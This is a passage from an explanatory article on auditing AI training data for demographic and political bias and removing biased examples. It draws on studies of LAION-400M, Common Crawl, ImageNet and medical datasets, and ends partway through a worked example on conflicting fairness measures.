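# Auditing Training Data and Removing Biased Examples to Reduce Bias in AI Models

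## How bias gets into training data, and where it can be corrected

An AI model learns patterns from its training data, which may be text, images or records. Some of these patterns are skewed, with one group of people appearing far less often than another, or mostly in a narrow set of roles. A model trained on such data may describe people unfairly, or work worse for some of them than for others. Developers can respond by changing the data, the training procedure, the finished model, or the text and images it produces.

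### How a model learns from examples

Developers train a modern AI model on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. The model is a network of small processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. When the network's output for an example is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for policymakers, describes how the network forms its own internal features during training. In an image model, features in the first layers represent edges and simple shapes, and those in deeper layers represent faces and objects.

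A language model is usually trained first to predict the next word of a text. If the training text refers to a nurse as "she" nine times as often as "he", the weights that predict the text best will favour "she". The algorithm measures error only against the text, so it does not separate facts about nurses from the habits of people who write about them.

Training happens in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and some harmful content. Next is pretraining, the first and largest run, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then uses smaller runs to shape how the model behaves. One kind is fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower dataset, such as a large set of X-ray images. Another kind rewards the model for answers that human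 raters prefer. Finally, developers build the model into a product, sometimes with a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

Bias can enter at several of these stages. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists skewed collections of text, labelers' subjective judgments, and amplification during fine-tuning. The remedy also depends on when the problem is found. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so a developer who finds a fault in the pretraining data after pretraining will rarely want to start again.

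### Data bias and model bias

Data bias is a property of a dataset that, if uncorrected, leads a model to treat or describe groups of people differently without justification. Model bias is that unjustified difference in the trained model's output. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and takes its definition of data bias from a technical report by the standards body ISO, which refers to properties that make systems "perform better or worse for different groups".

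For model bias there is a standard kind of test, which Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, write down as follows. Choose a measure M, such as accuracy or the rate of false alarms. Compute it separately for each social group, and require for any two groups G and G′ that

$$|M(G) - M(G')| \le \epsilon$$

where ε is the largest gap one is willing to tolerate. With a language model, M might be the probability of some word after "The woman was known for", and the comparison would be the probability of the same word after "The man was known for". Both M and ε are choices, and people disagree about them.

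A dataset makes no predictions, so auditors cannot run this test on it. They can only count what it contains and guess how a model trained on it will behave.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested whether gender bias in training data predicts gender bias in models. LAION-400M is a public set of 400 million captioned images from the web. For each of more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers found the captions containing the word and calculated the share of their images that show women, leaving out images that show both sexes. They then measured gender bias on the same words in two kinds of model: CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from descriptions and was trained on a larger, related dataset. A linear fit to the shares from the training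 data predicts about 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias.

That is a lot for such a crude count to explain, but it leaves about a third to other causes, such as indirect associations between words or amplification by the training procedure. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because the words too rarely appear with people who are not white. The figure is also a correlation, since Girrbach and colleagues did not change the data and train a new model on it. That experiment would be the most useful one for someone who wants to correct the data.

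### The main forms of data bias

Görge and colleagues list sixteen types of data bias in text alone and call the list incomplete. Most of the examples researchers discuss take one of four broad forms.

The simplest kind of bias in training data is under-representation, where a group appears less often than in a stated reference, such as equal shares or the group's share of the population. Software found nearly 200 million people in the images of LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues report that about 42% of them look like men and 35% like women, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% look white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people, but the software could not assign a race to more than half of the people. Text has similar gaps. Görge and colleagues counted gendered words such as "he" and "bride" in a sample of web pages, news and English Wikipedia. Their imbalance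 score runs from 0, for equal shares, to 0.5, where only one sex appears. The sample scored 0.216, or about 72% male words and 28% female.

Stereotyped content is another source of bias: a group may appear often enough, but in negative contexts. Girrbach and colleagues selected the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with the whole dataset, these images had about three times the share of people who look Middle Eastern. The share of men was 57% higher and that of Black people 51% higher, while the share of white people was 22% lower.

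Training data is more clearly at fault for a stereotype when the stereotype is inaccurate. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) checked the stereotype that women are younger than men. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. Yet women are on average 6.5 years younger than men in a large dataset of celebrity photographs from the film site IMDb, and 5.12 years younger, as estimated by software, in UTK, a set of face photographs for training models. The IMDb figure is weak evidence by itself because film stars are a poor sample of the workforce. Google image results for occupations are a better comparison, and they also show women as younger. In sales, women were the older group in every census year the researchers examined, but men were older in the image results.

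The same association appeared in nine language models trained on internet text, and in ChatGPT. According to Nature Asia's press summary of the work, ChatGPT wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the match between data and model is only suggestive evidence that the bias came from its training data.

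In the third form, biased labels, the bias is in the answer attached to each example. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a program that US health systems used to pick out patients who needed extra help. The program predicted each patient's future health care costs and used them as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients have worse access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

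More data would not have fixed this, since every additional record would have carried the same skewed label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that this was not model bias in the conventional sense. The program predicted cost, and the mistake was choosing cost as the target when the goal was to predict need. Cost would have passed an ordinary validity check because it is reliable and well measured.

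The last form is the spurious correlation, a link that holds in the dataset but has no bearing on the task. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) trained models to sort celebrity photographs into "young" and "old". They deliberately chose training photographs in which old men and young women outnumbered old women and young men by four to one, about 40,000 to 10,000. A model can do well on most of this set by using signs of sex instead of age, but this shortcut fails on old women and young men. After ordinary training, the model's worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it did worst) was 56.7%, not much better than random guessing.

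A dataset like this can have as many women as men, and as many old faces as young ones, so counting by sex alone or age alone would not reveal the link between them. Such links also occur without an experimenter creating them. In the collection these photographs come from, 94% of the people labeled "blond" are women.

Forms of bias differ in where they appear in the data, which limits what a developer can do about them. A sentence that states a stereotype outright is objectionable by itself, so someone can find it and delete it. Under-representation exists only across the whole dataset. In the face photographs, the problem is the proportions rather than any single picture of an old man.

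### Where bias can be corrected

Older work on machine learning divided bias corrections into those made before, during and after training. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers applied this scheme to language models. Gallegos and colleagues split the last stage in two, which gives four places to correct bias: the data, the training procedure, the finished model, and its outputs.

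Work on the data comes first and has three steps. An audit systematically examines a dataset's contents, sources and labels to find its skews. Removal takes out examples that developers judge to cause bias, based on their content, source or estimated effect on the model. Addition supplies what is missing, using newly collected examples, synthetic ones, or copies of existing ones with "he" changed to "she". Developers can also keep every example and change only how much each one counts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that developers risk discarding informative data and erasing legitimate differences between groups.

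A developer who prefers to leave the data as it is can change the training procedure, for instance by making unfair results count as errors that the algorithm must reduce. This usually involves a trade-off between fairness and overall performance. Developers can also adjust a finished model without further training, for example by shifting the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. The last place to intervene is the outputs, where a program can rewrite harmful words or a guardrail (a classifier that checks prompts and answers while the model is in use) can block them. Rules that require a model to be neutral also apply to outputs, and they don't specify how the developer must achieve neutrality. Late corrections leave the cause of the bias in place, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* adds that they may create new biases.

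Post-training does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it changes the model by training it further on new data. Developers can therefore correct the data at this stage, at a small fraction of the cost of a new pretraining run. Görge and colleagues point out that researchers studying debiased data typically fine-tune an existing model on the corrected dataset instead of training one from scratch. Such experiments test whether a little clean data can shift a model that has already learned from much more data. They do not test how the model would have turned out if the original data had been clean.

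Another argument for acting early comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes curating and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model whose weights anyone can download. This claim concerns misuse, but part of the reasoning also applies to bias, since anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can leave out the output filter.

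### From tables to web-scale corpora

Researchers debated statistical tests for unfair decisions in the 1960s and 1970s, in the wake of the American civil rights movement, and then largely dropped the subject. Computer scientists took it up again around 2010, in research on fairness in machine learning. Gallegos and colleagues cite 2012 work by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders among the sources for their definition of fairness between groups.

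The data in this early period was mostly tabular. Each row stood for a person, such as a loan applicant or a defendant, and a column often recorded the person's sex or race. An auditor could sort the rows by that column and compare the groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The software's maker disputed the analysis, and research on fairness grew quickly afterwards.

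Developers used to train a separate model for each task on a fairly small dataset made for the purpose. They now train general models on whatever the web provides, which for language models can mean trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even for LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from 2021, a person looking at one image per second without sleep would need more than twelve years to see every image. Jain and colleagues call it infeasible to curate datasets of this size by hand. Existing tools are not yet fully suited to this data. Görge and colleagues note that two well-known ones, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, deal mainly with tables or model outputs, not with bias in raw text.

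Collections of web pages or photographs are hard to audit not only because they are large, but also because they don't record the sex or race of the people in them. A person or a program has to guess these before anyone can count how many people belong to each group.

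## How a dataset is audited for bias

Dataset audits follow much the same steps for text, photographs and patient records. Auditors choose a characteristic of people, such as sex, and the groups to compare. They draw a sample, find the examples that refer to each group, and measure some property of those examples. People check part of this work before the auditors report it. The choices at each step can change the result, sometimes by a lot.

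### The steps of an audit

The choice of groups limits what an audit can find. Görge and colleagues, who built a set of tools for auditing and correcting text, compared two sexes, three age groups and five religions, so their results do not cover Sikhs or atheists. For LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, Girrbach and colleagues took seven racial categories from earlier datasets. They acknowledge that the list is inconsistent because it mixes race ("Black") with region and culture ("Southeast Asian").

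The auditor then takes a sample, because most text collections are too large to analyse in full, even by machine. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) needed about 24 hours on one high-end chip to classify 100,000 documents by political leaning. A random sample works well for measuring common properties, such as the share of male words, but badly for rare ones. If one document in a million contains a particular slur, a sample of 200,000 documents will probably not contain it.

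People are harder to find in images than in text, where an auditor can start by searching for words like "she". Girrbach and colleagues ran software that drew a box around every person it detected in LAION-400M, which gave 277 million boxes. They discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software and people no longer reliably agree on a person's sex. They then counted the remaining people, roughly 200 million, by sex and race.

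Other people will use the report to decide whether to use the data. One proposed format is the datasheet, a standard document in which a dataset's creators describe how they collected it. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) presents datasheets as a remedy for secrecy about how datasets are made. A datasheet should include the date of collection, because audits of the same dataset a few years apart can examine slightly different images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses, and images disappear from the web, so the copy that Girrbach and colleagues downloaded in September 2022 holds only 90.7% of the original image-text pairs.

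### What word lists, classifiers and people get wrong

Counting words from a list takes the fewest resources of any auditing method, and anyone can inspect the list and rerun the count. Errors come from poorly chosen words. Görge and colleagues found that lists in common use count "nurse" as a female word, which builds the stereotype into the measurement, or include animals such as "cow" and "bull". To make better lists, they had a language model propose hundreds of words per group, kept those that were frequent in real text, and had a person remove bad choices, such as "manager" as a male word and "European" as a Christian one. This left 142 pairs of words for gender.

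The length of the word lists mattered little. The gender score hardly changed after the 30 most frequent words, presumably because "he", "she" and a few others make up most of the mentions. The gaps in the lists are a bigger problem. They exclude names, because a name like Jordan fits either sex, so a sentence that refers to someone only by name isn't counted. Middle age is even harder to measure. Only 19 words for it passed the check, against 83 for the young and 81 for the old, since a word like "parent" can fit any of the three groups. Görge and colleagues repeated the count with 19 words for every group and got nearly the same score. But that doesn't fully resolve the problem, because writers rarely call a middle-aged person middle-aged, and word lists can't detect an age that the text leaves out.

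Classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories, can pick up meanings that a list of words cannot, but they tend to do much worse on real text than on the tests their makers use. One program for detecting stereotypes was right 93.4% of the time on StereoSet, a set of sentences written for such tests, but only 58.2% of the time on 134 sentences from web pages, news and Wikipedia. Görge and colleagues reached 79.9% on the real sentences with their own method, in which one language model flags possible stereotypes and a larger one assesses how strongly each is worded. Both figures for real text need some caution. The sentences are not typical, because the researchers chose them partly by how much the programs agreed on them, and the 79.9% also depends on a cut-off tuned to the same sentences.

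Human judgment is the usual standard for checking these tools, but people disagree too. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the race of the person in 648 images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between the software and each person, so the software did about as well as a second person would have. The disagreement between the two people also suggests that race is hard to judge reliably from a photograph. They disagreed most when distinguishing among white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian faces.

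The software did not confuse men with women, though it sometimes based the label on clothing when most of the person was hidden. Human checks also cover few images because they are slow. To test the boxes drawn around people, one person looked at 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In the rest, the software had missed someone or boxed something that was not a person.

### Calculating a representation score

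Once the auditors have counted the mentions of each group, they can compare the counts with a reference. The imbalance score that Görge and colleagues use is the demographic representation score:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| p_i - q_i \right|$$

Here M is the number of groups, p is a group's share of all mentions, and q is its share in the reference. If all groups have equal shares in the reference, q is 1/M.

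Their corpus of about 50 million tokens contains 827,704 mentions, of which 235,461 (28.4%) are female and 592,243 (71.6%) are male. Each share differs from the reference of one half by 0.2155. The score is half the sum of these two differences, or about 0.216. It is the fraction of mentions that would have to switch groups to match the reference. In this case, 178,391 male mentions would have to become female.

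With M groups, the highest possible score is 1 − 1/M, which occurs when one group gets every mention and the reference is equal shares. For two groups that is 0.5. Because the maximum varies with M, raw scores for different characteristics are not directly comparable. Görge and colleagues give the maximum as 1/M, which is right only for two groups, and their own scores for age and religion exceed it.

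| Characteristic | Groups | Largest group's share of mentions | Score | Maximum | Score as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | Male, 72% | 0.216 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Age | 3 | Young, 69% | 0.355 | 0.667 | 53% |
| Religion | 5 | Christian, 61% | 0.409 | 0.8 | 51% |

The formula also works with references other than equal shares, such as population shares. If women are 51% of the population, the score rises only slightly, from 0.216 to 0.226. But if the corpus is about a profession in which 30% of the members are women, and that share is the reference, the same counts give a score of 0.016, which is close to perfect representation.

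For religion, changing the reference can reverse the finding. Christianity's share of the mentions is 41 percentage points too high if the reference is equal shares for all five religions, but 29 points too low if the reference is a country where 90% of their followers are Christian. The score doesn't show whether a group is over- or underrepresented, so an auditor who publishes it without the counts and the reference leaves out most of the information.

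### How web text describes each group

The representation score counts mentions regardless of their tone. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM measured how text from Common Crawl describes different groups. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and the most widely used source of pretraining data for language models. The researchers sampled more than 3 million English documents and split them into sentences.

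The researchers began with 97 keywords for characteristics such as nationality, religion and disability. Keywords alone produce many false hits, since "blind" may describe a person or a date. So they wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity", and trained a small classifier to decide whether a sentence uses the word in that sense. This keeps a sentence about Asian visitors, for example, but removes one about Asian cuisine. A second classifier then labelled each remaining sentence's regard for the group as positive, neutral or negative.

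The researchers first used a frequency ratio to find the words associated with each group. For a word w and a group a, they divided the probability of w in sentences about a by its average probability across all groups of that kind. A ratio of 3 means the word is three times as common in sentences about that group as it is on average. The results were mostly unhelpful. For example, the top words for "arab" were words such as "palestinian" and "syrian", which are not stereotypes.

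They then computed a second ratio, for how strongly the combination of word and group is associated with negative regard, and ranked words by the smaller of the two ratios. A word ranks high only if it is both unusually common with the group and unusually negative. The list for "arab" now began with "terrorist", and the list for "black" included "fatally", "shot" and "misconduct". The same calculation for positive regard gave "generosity" and "hospitality" for Arabs.

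Among the racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of sentences with negative regard, over 20%, and "supremacist" and "racists" were among the words most typical of those sentences. This is probably because writers seldom mention that a person is white unless race is the subject, and news about race is often bad. One of the sentences labelled negative, for example, reports that three white men attacked someone while making racist comments. The classifier measures the tone of a sentence towards the people in it, whether or not the sentence is accurate or fair, so the result doesn't show that the web is more prejudiced against white people than against other groups.

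Larger language models labelled the sentences used to train the small classifiers, and they also checked the test set for regard. The small model's F1 score on that test set, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This mainly shows that the small model reproduces the large models' labels well. If the large models mislabel the tone of text about some group, the small one will too. For the step that sorts out word senses, people also checked a few keywords, and they agreed with the models about as well as with each other.

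Udagawa and colleagues also tried removing negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The probability of "supremacist" in sentences about white people fell to 19% of its earlier value, and the probability of "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs fell to 46%. They did not train a model on the filtered data, so the effect on model bias is unknown.

### Political content in open training data

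Several studies have found that large commercial language models give left-leaning answers to political questions. Left-leaning training data is an obvious possible cause, but most developers publish little about their data. Ceron and colleagues therefore studied OLMo 3, Falcon and Pythia, three model families with public training data. Only OLMo 3 had complete data for both pretraining and post-training.

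The researchers sampled documents from six datasets and had language models label each one left, right or neutral (which includes everything that isn't political), based on its wording, its positions and what it covers or omits. They also determined whether the political documents supported or opposed policies in eight areas, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection. They then tested the models' own stances in the same areas and compared them with those in the documents.

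Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. In the pretraining data, the ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In OLMo 3's post-training data, it was 6.29 to one among the worked examples of good answers and 4.47 to one among the examples that teach the model which answers people prefer. Political text made up about 5.4% of pretraining documents on average and 2.5% in post-training. Left-leaning documents more often dealt with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often dealt with taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

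The researchers tested the classifiers that produced these labels on news articles that experts had rated by hand. The classifiers recognised only about half of the left-leaning articles, against roughly 70% of the right-leaning ones, and mostly mistook the rest for neutral. If they make the same errors on web text, the real skew is larger than the reported one. They also gave a political label to about one neutral article in ten. That is a concern in corpora that are about 95% neutral, although most neutral web pages have nothing to do with politics and should be easier to classify than news.

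The researchers also counted documents from news outlets of known political leaning, a check that relies less on the classifier. In Falcon's data, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones, a ratio of about six to one. Some of that imbalance comes from the list of outlets, which has 74 on the left and 20 on the right, and this weakens the check. Per outlet, the ratio is only about 1.6 to one.

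The stances in the data closely matched those of the models. The correlation across the eight policy areas averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was highest, at 0.96, for OLMo 3 after training on the worked examples. For Pythia it was 0.66, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few policy areas.

Ceron and colleagues are clear, with good reason, that this does not establish cause. As with the LAION-400M findings, nobody retrained a model on altered data. Eight policy areas are also few data points for a correlation. I think the similarity of the corpora is a more serious problem.

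The stances in different developers' training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own. A high correlation between a model's stances and those in its corpus is what one would expect if models learn their stances from their data, but it is weak evidence that any particular corpus produced any particular model's views. OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training began, which is evidence against blaming post-training alone.

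Ceron and colleagues recommend that developers document what their data contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. They think full neutrality cannot be achieved, and they do not recommend equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text.

### What image audits found, and what happened next

Audits have led to the removal of data, most clearly from older image datasets. ImageNet, built in 2009, has about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a twentieth-century database of English nouns. ImageNet's creators left out the categories that WordNet marked as offensive, but other offensive categories remained. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes a project that let people upload pictures of themselves and see which ImageNet labels a program gave them. The labels included "rape suspect" and "alcoholic".

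Yang and colleagues, some of them members of the ImageNet team, went through all 2,832 of ImageNet's categories of people. Twelve graduate students flagged any category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend when misapplied, such as a religion or sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 images, just over half of ImageNet's pictures of people.

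The researchers judged that only 158 of the 1,239 remaining categories describe something a photograph can show. A photograph doesn't show whether someone is a philanthropist, so a person asked to pick out philanthropists can only go by their own idea of what one looks like. Yang and colleagues planned to remove the flagged categories and advised developers to train only on the 158. The effect on existing models was probably modest, because most research used a subset of 1,000 categories that included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

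80 Million Tiny Images also took its categories, more than 50,000 of them, from WordNet, and researchers had cited it over 1,700 times. Prabhu and Birhane reported in *Large image datasets* (2020) that some of its categories were racist and misogynistic slurs. They recommended removing the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team planned to do, but the dataset's creators withdrew all of it. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the creators as saying that there were too many images and that, at 32 by 32 pixels, they were too small for people to recognise their content reliably. The creators could easily have deleted the slurs from the list of categories, but nobody could have reliably checked the remaining images.

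*Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that other dataset creators blurred the people in their images or published a filtered version. It also mentions the withdrawal of MS Celeb, a collection of celebrity faces. Prabhu and Birhane suggested replacing some images with new ones of people who had consented and been paid, but worried that only wealthy institutions could then afford to build datasets.

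LAION-400M can't be audited by having a dozen students read a list of categories, because it has free-form captions instead. Earlier audits examined parts of it and of its 2-billion-image successor, and found hateful text. Girrbach and colleagues note that models trained on the larger set showed more bias, so adding data did not reduce it.

### Finding shortcuts in medical data

Audits of medical data often look for features that let a model guess the diagnosis without examining the disease, rather than for offensive content or missing groups. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, gives an example. Suppose skin photographs come from a cancer clinic and a general clinic, and the cancer clinic often places a ruler beside a growth to track its size. A model can then learn that rulers mean cancer, and it will fail on a patient's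 own phone picture.

The article describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how it works. For each recorded attribute A, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, the tool estimates two quantities. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer Y:

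$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The researchers rescale the result so that 0 means the attribute provides no information about the answer and 1 means it fully determines the answer. Detectability is how well software can infer the attribute from the image or text itself. To estimate it, the researchers train a model to predict A, then compare its predictions with the true values on examples held back from training. An attribute is a likely shortcut when both quantities are high, because a model can then detect the attribute and use it to improve its predictions.

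In a dataset of 25,331 photographs of skin growths, the attributes with the highest combined utility and detectability were the year of the picture and its original height and width. Their utility was only about 0.05, but their detectability was above 0.86, even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The researchers interpret image size as a stand-in for the camera or the clinic. Age had a utility of 0.035 and was much harder to detect. Skin colour had a utility of zero.

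To test how much a shortcut with a utility of 0.05 could affect a model, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative as the real attribute, and trained a model on them. When they tested the model on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis, its AUC fell by about 0.2. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This is a worst case, because the mark was always visible and its link to the diagnosis was completely reversed. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the tool, used artificial marks in a similar way and reliably found ones that were nearly imperceptible.

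The researchers also audited 5,201 passages from medical records, which models had to check for language that stigmatises patients. In two of three tasks, the clinic's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty can still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all obstetrics patients in these records were women and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black.

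G-AUDIT ranks the attributes that might bias a model, and a medical expert has to decide which of them are a problem. An attribute with high utility and detectability may be a real sign of disease, which a model ought to use. The tool also does not detect under-representation. A utility of zero for skin colour means that skin colour does not help predict the diagnosis in this dataset, which could be true even if very few patients had dark skin.

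### What an audit cannot see

Outsiders can audit only the datasets they can obtain. Ceron and colleagues note that most developers of language models disclose little or nothing about their training data, including many that let anyone download the finished model. Public audits therefore cover open datasets, while the models most people use are trained on private ones. Developers also have an incentive to keep data private, because disclosure can expose its flaws. Tiny Images was withdrawn because outsiders could inspect its labels, and a private dataset with the same labels might still be in use. Prabhu and Birhane argue for open datasets on these grounds. Unless developers share their data or a law requires them to, outsiders can test a model's outputs for bias but cannot establish which data it came from.

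Some bias lies in the pattern across many examples rather than in any single one, and access to the data does not solve this problem. Tools that read one sentence at a time cannot find such bias. The stereotype detector of Görge and colleagues can even miss an open insult if it spans two sentences.

Counting finds only the skewed proportions that someone thought to count. The 97 keywords that Udagawa and colleagues used can form 4,656 pairs, such as "asian" with "deaf", and many pairs would appear in too few sentences to give a reliable result. The records that G-AUDIT used for the skin photographs include each picture's height in pixels but not whether it shows a ruler, so the tool cannot rank rulers as a risk until someone labels the photographs that show one.

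## Deciding which examples count as biased

An audit may find that 72% of the gendered words in a corpus are male, but a developer who wants to correct this still needs a rule for deciding which sentences are biased and should be deleted. Most approaches use one of four rules, based on an example's content, its label, its effect on the model, or the share of the data it belongs to. These rules often select different examples.

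### Four rules for removal

Under a content rule, a developer removes an example if it expresses prejudice against a group. The developer judges the example itself, with enough of the surrounding text to tell who is speaking and why. The best judges are people who know both the language and the group, but in a large corpus developers have to rely on word lists or classifiers. Even careful readers disagree about what to remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from Common Crawl. They agreed on 85% of the sentences. But they wanted to keep most of them, so they would often have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The sentences were also harder to judge than average, because the researchers favoured those on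 which automated systems disagreed.

A label rule applies when the answer attached to an example is wrong. An expert in the field has to judge this using evidence from outside the dataset, such as a biopsy result for a photograph of a skin growth. One wrong label does not demonstrate bias; the expert must also find that errors are more common for one group or consistently favour another. Ordinary text has no labels, so the nearest equivalent is checking whether a statement is false.

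An effect rule depends on what an example does to the trained model. Let Δ(D) be the size of some gap between groups, such as a difference in accuracy, in a model trained on dataset D. An example z counts as biased if

$$\Delta(D) - \Delta(D \setminus \{z\}) > 0$$

which means that the gap narrows when the developer trains the model without z. Direct proof would require a new training run for every example. Even then, two runs on identical data can give slightly different models, and this noise would usually hide the effect of one example. Researchers therefore estimate effects with attribution scores, or test large groups of examples together. The calculation is automatic, but people have to choose the groups and the gap.

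Under a proportion rule, a developer removes examples from any part of the data whose share is larger than its share in a reference. The developer finds the surplus by counting, and the main judgment is which reference to use. No particular example is at fault, so the developer can choose which ones to remove at random. The rule can be wasteful. In the corpus that Görge and colleagues audited, equal shares would require deleting about 357,000 male mentions, or three in every five.

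### Five hard cases

The rules give the same result in easy cases, such as when a false, hostile claim about a group appears thousands of times. They give different results for the examples below.

| Example | Content rule | Label rule | Effect rule | Proportion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History book quoting a slur | Keep, but a word list would remove it | Keep | Unclear without a test | Keep |
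| Accurate statistic on who holds which jobs | Keep | Keep | May remove | Depends on the reference |
| Reclaimed slur | Depends on the speaker | Keep, and correct any "hateful" label | Unclear without a test | Keep |
| Medical records shaped by unequal access to care | Keep | Relabel if the label stands for need | May remove some | Depends on the mix of patients |
| Partisan editorial | Keep, unless it attacks a group | Keep, unless its facts are wrong | Depends on the political target | Remove if its side is over-represented |

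A history of segregation may quote a slur to show how officials spoke. A word list would flag the passage, but a human reader can see that the historian is not endorsing the slur. Training on the passage could help or harm a model. It makes the slur slightly more likely to appear in the model's output, but it can also teach the model that the word is an insult.

An example's accuracy and its effect on the model conflict most directly in job statistics. Suppose a labour report correctly states that 90% of a country's nurses are women. The sentence is accurate and unprejudiced, but training on it strengthens the model's link between "nurse" and "she". If a developer measures bias as the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after "the nurse said that", and removes examples that widen this difference, the developer could delete a true statement.

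A reclaimed slur is an insult from one speaker and a term of pride from another. Stranisci and colleagues give the example of a web page that describes a character as "a blonde baby dyke". Automated systems flagged the sentence, but the human readers would have kept it. A content rule therefore needs a judge who knows how the group uses the word. If the sentence is in a dataset for training hate-speech detectors and someone has labelled it hateful, the label rule means correcting the label and keeping the text. Stranisci and colleagues also asked their readers what harm could come from keeping each sentence and from removing it. Removal matters here because deleting reclaimed slurs can also delete much of what a group writes about itself.

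The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, although hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Each record was accurate and free of prejudice, but a label that was correct for predicting spending was a poor guide to need. A doctor could establish this only with a separate measure of illness. The remedy is a better label. Deleting records or including equal numbers of Black and white patients would not help much, because the records would still have the same kind of label.

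An editor can check the facts in a partisan editorial, but there is no correct answer to check its opinions against. Ceron and colleagues call models' political leanings "stances" because people often take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. They also point out that a neutral account of a country's tax system becomes political if it is changed slightly to focus on the system's inefficiencies. Two people who labelled documents for the project agreed closely on which ones favoured environmental protection (kappa 0.89), but much less on financial policy (0.48).

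Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the corpora that Ceron and colleagues audited. A developer who applied the proportion rule to these corpora, with equal shares as the reference, would delete some left-leaning editorials and keep right-leaning ones that are just as one-sided. Someone who objected to partisan writing itself would delete both kinds, and the remaining text could still lean either way.

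### Why fairness measures conflict

A developer who uses the effect rule must choose how to measure the gap between groups. Common measures conflict when the groups differ in their base rate, which is the share of people with the property the model predicts.

Suppose a model shortlists job applicants from two groups of 100 people each. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. In both groups, the model shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. It therefore shortlists 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from A, and 16 of each from B. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it shortlists 50% of A and only 32% of B.

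To equalize shortlisting rates, the developer deletes the records of 60 unqualified people in B from the training data, which has the same make-up as the applicants. That leaves 20 qualified people out of 40, the same proportion as in A. Suppose the retrained model treats A as before but now shortlists more of B's applicants, for a total of 18 qualified and 32 unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B before removal | Group B after removal |
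|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 50% | 32% | 50% |
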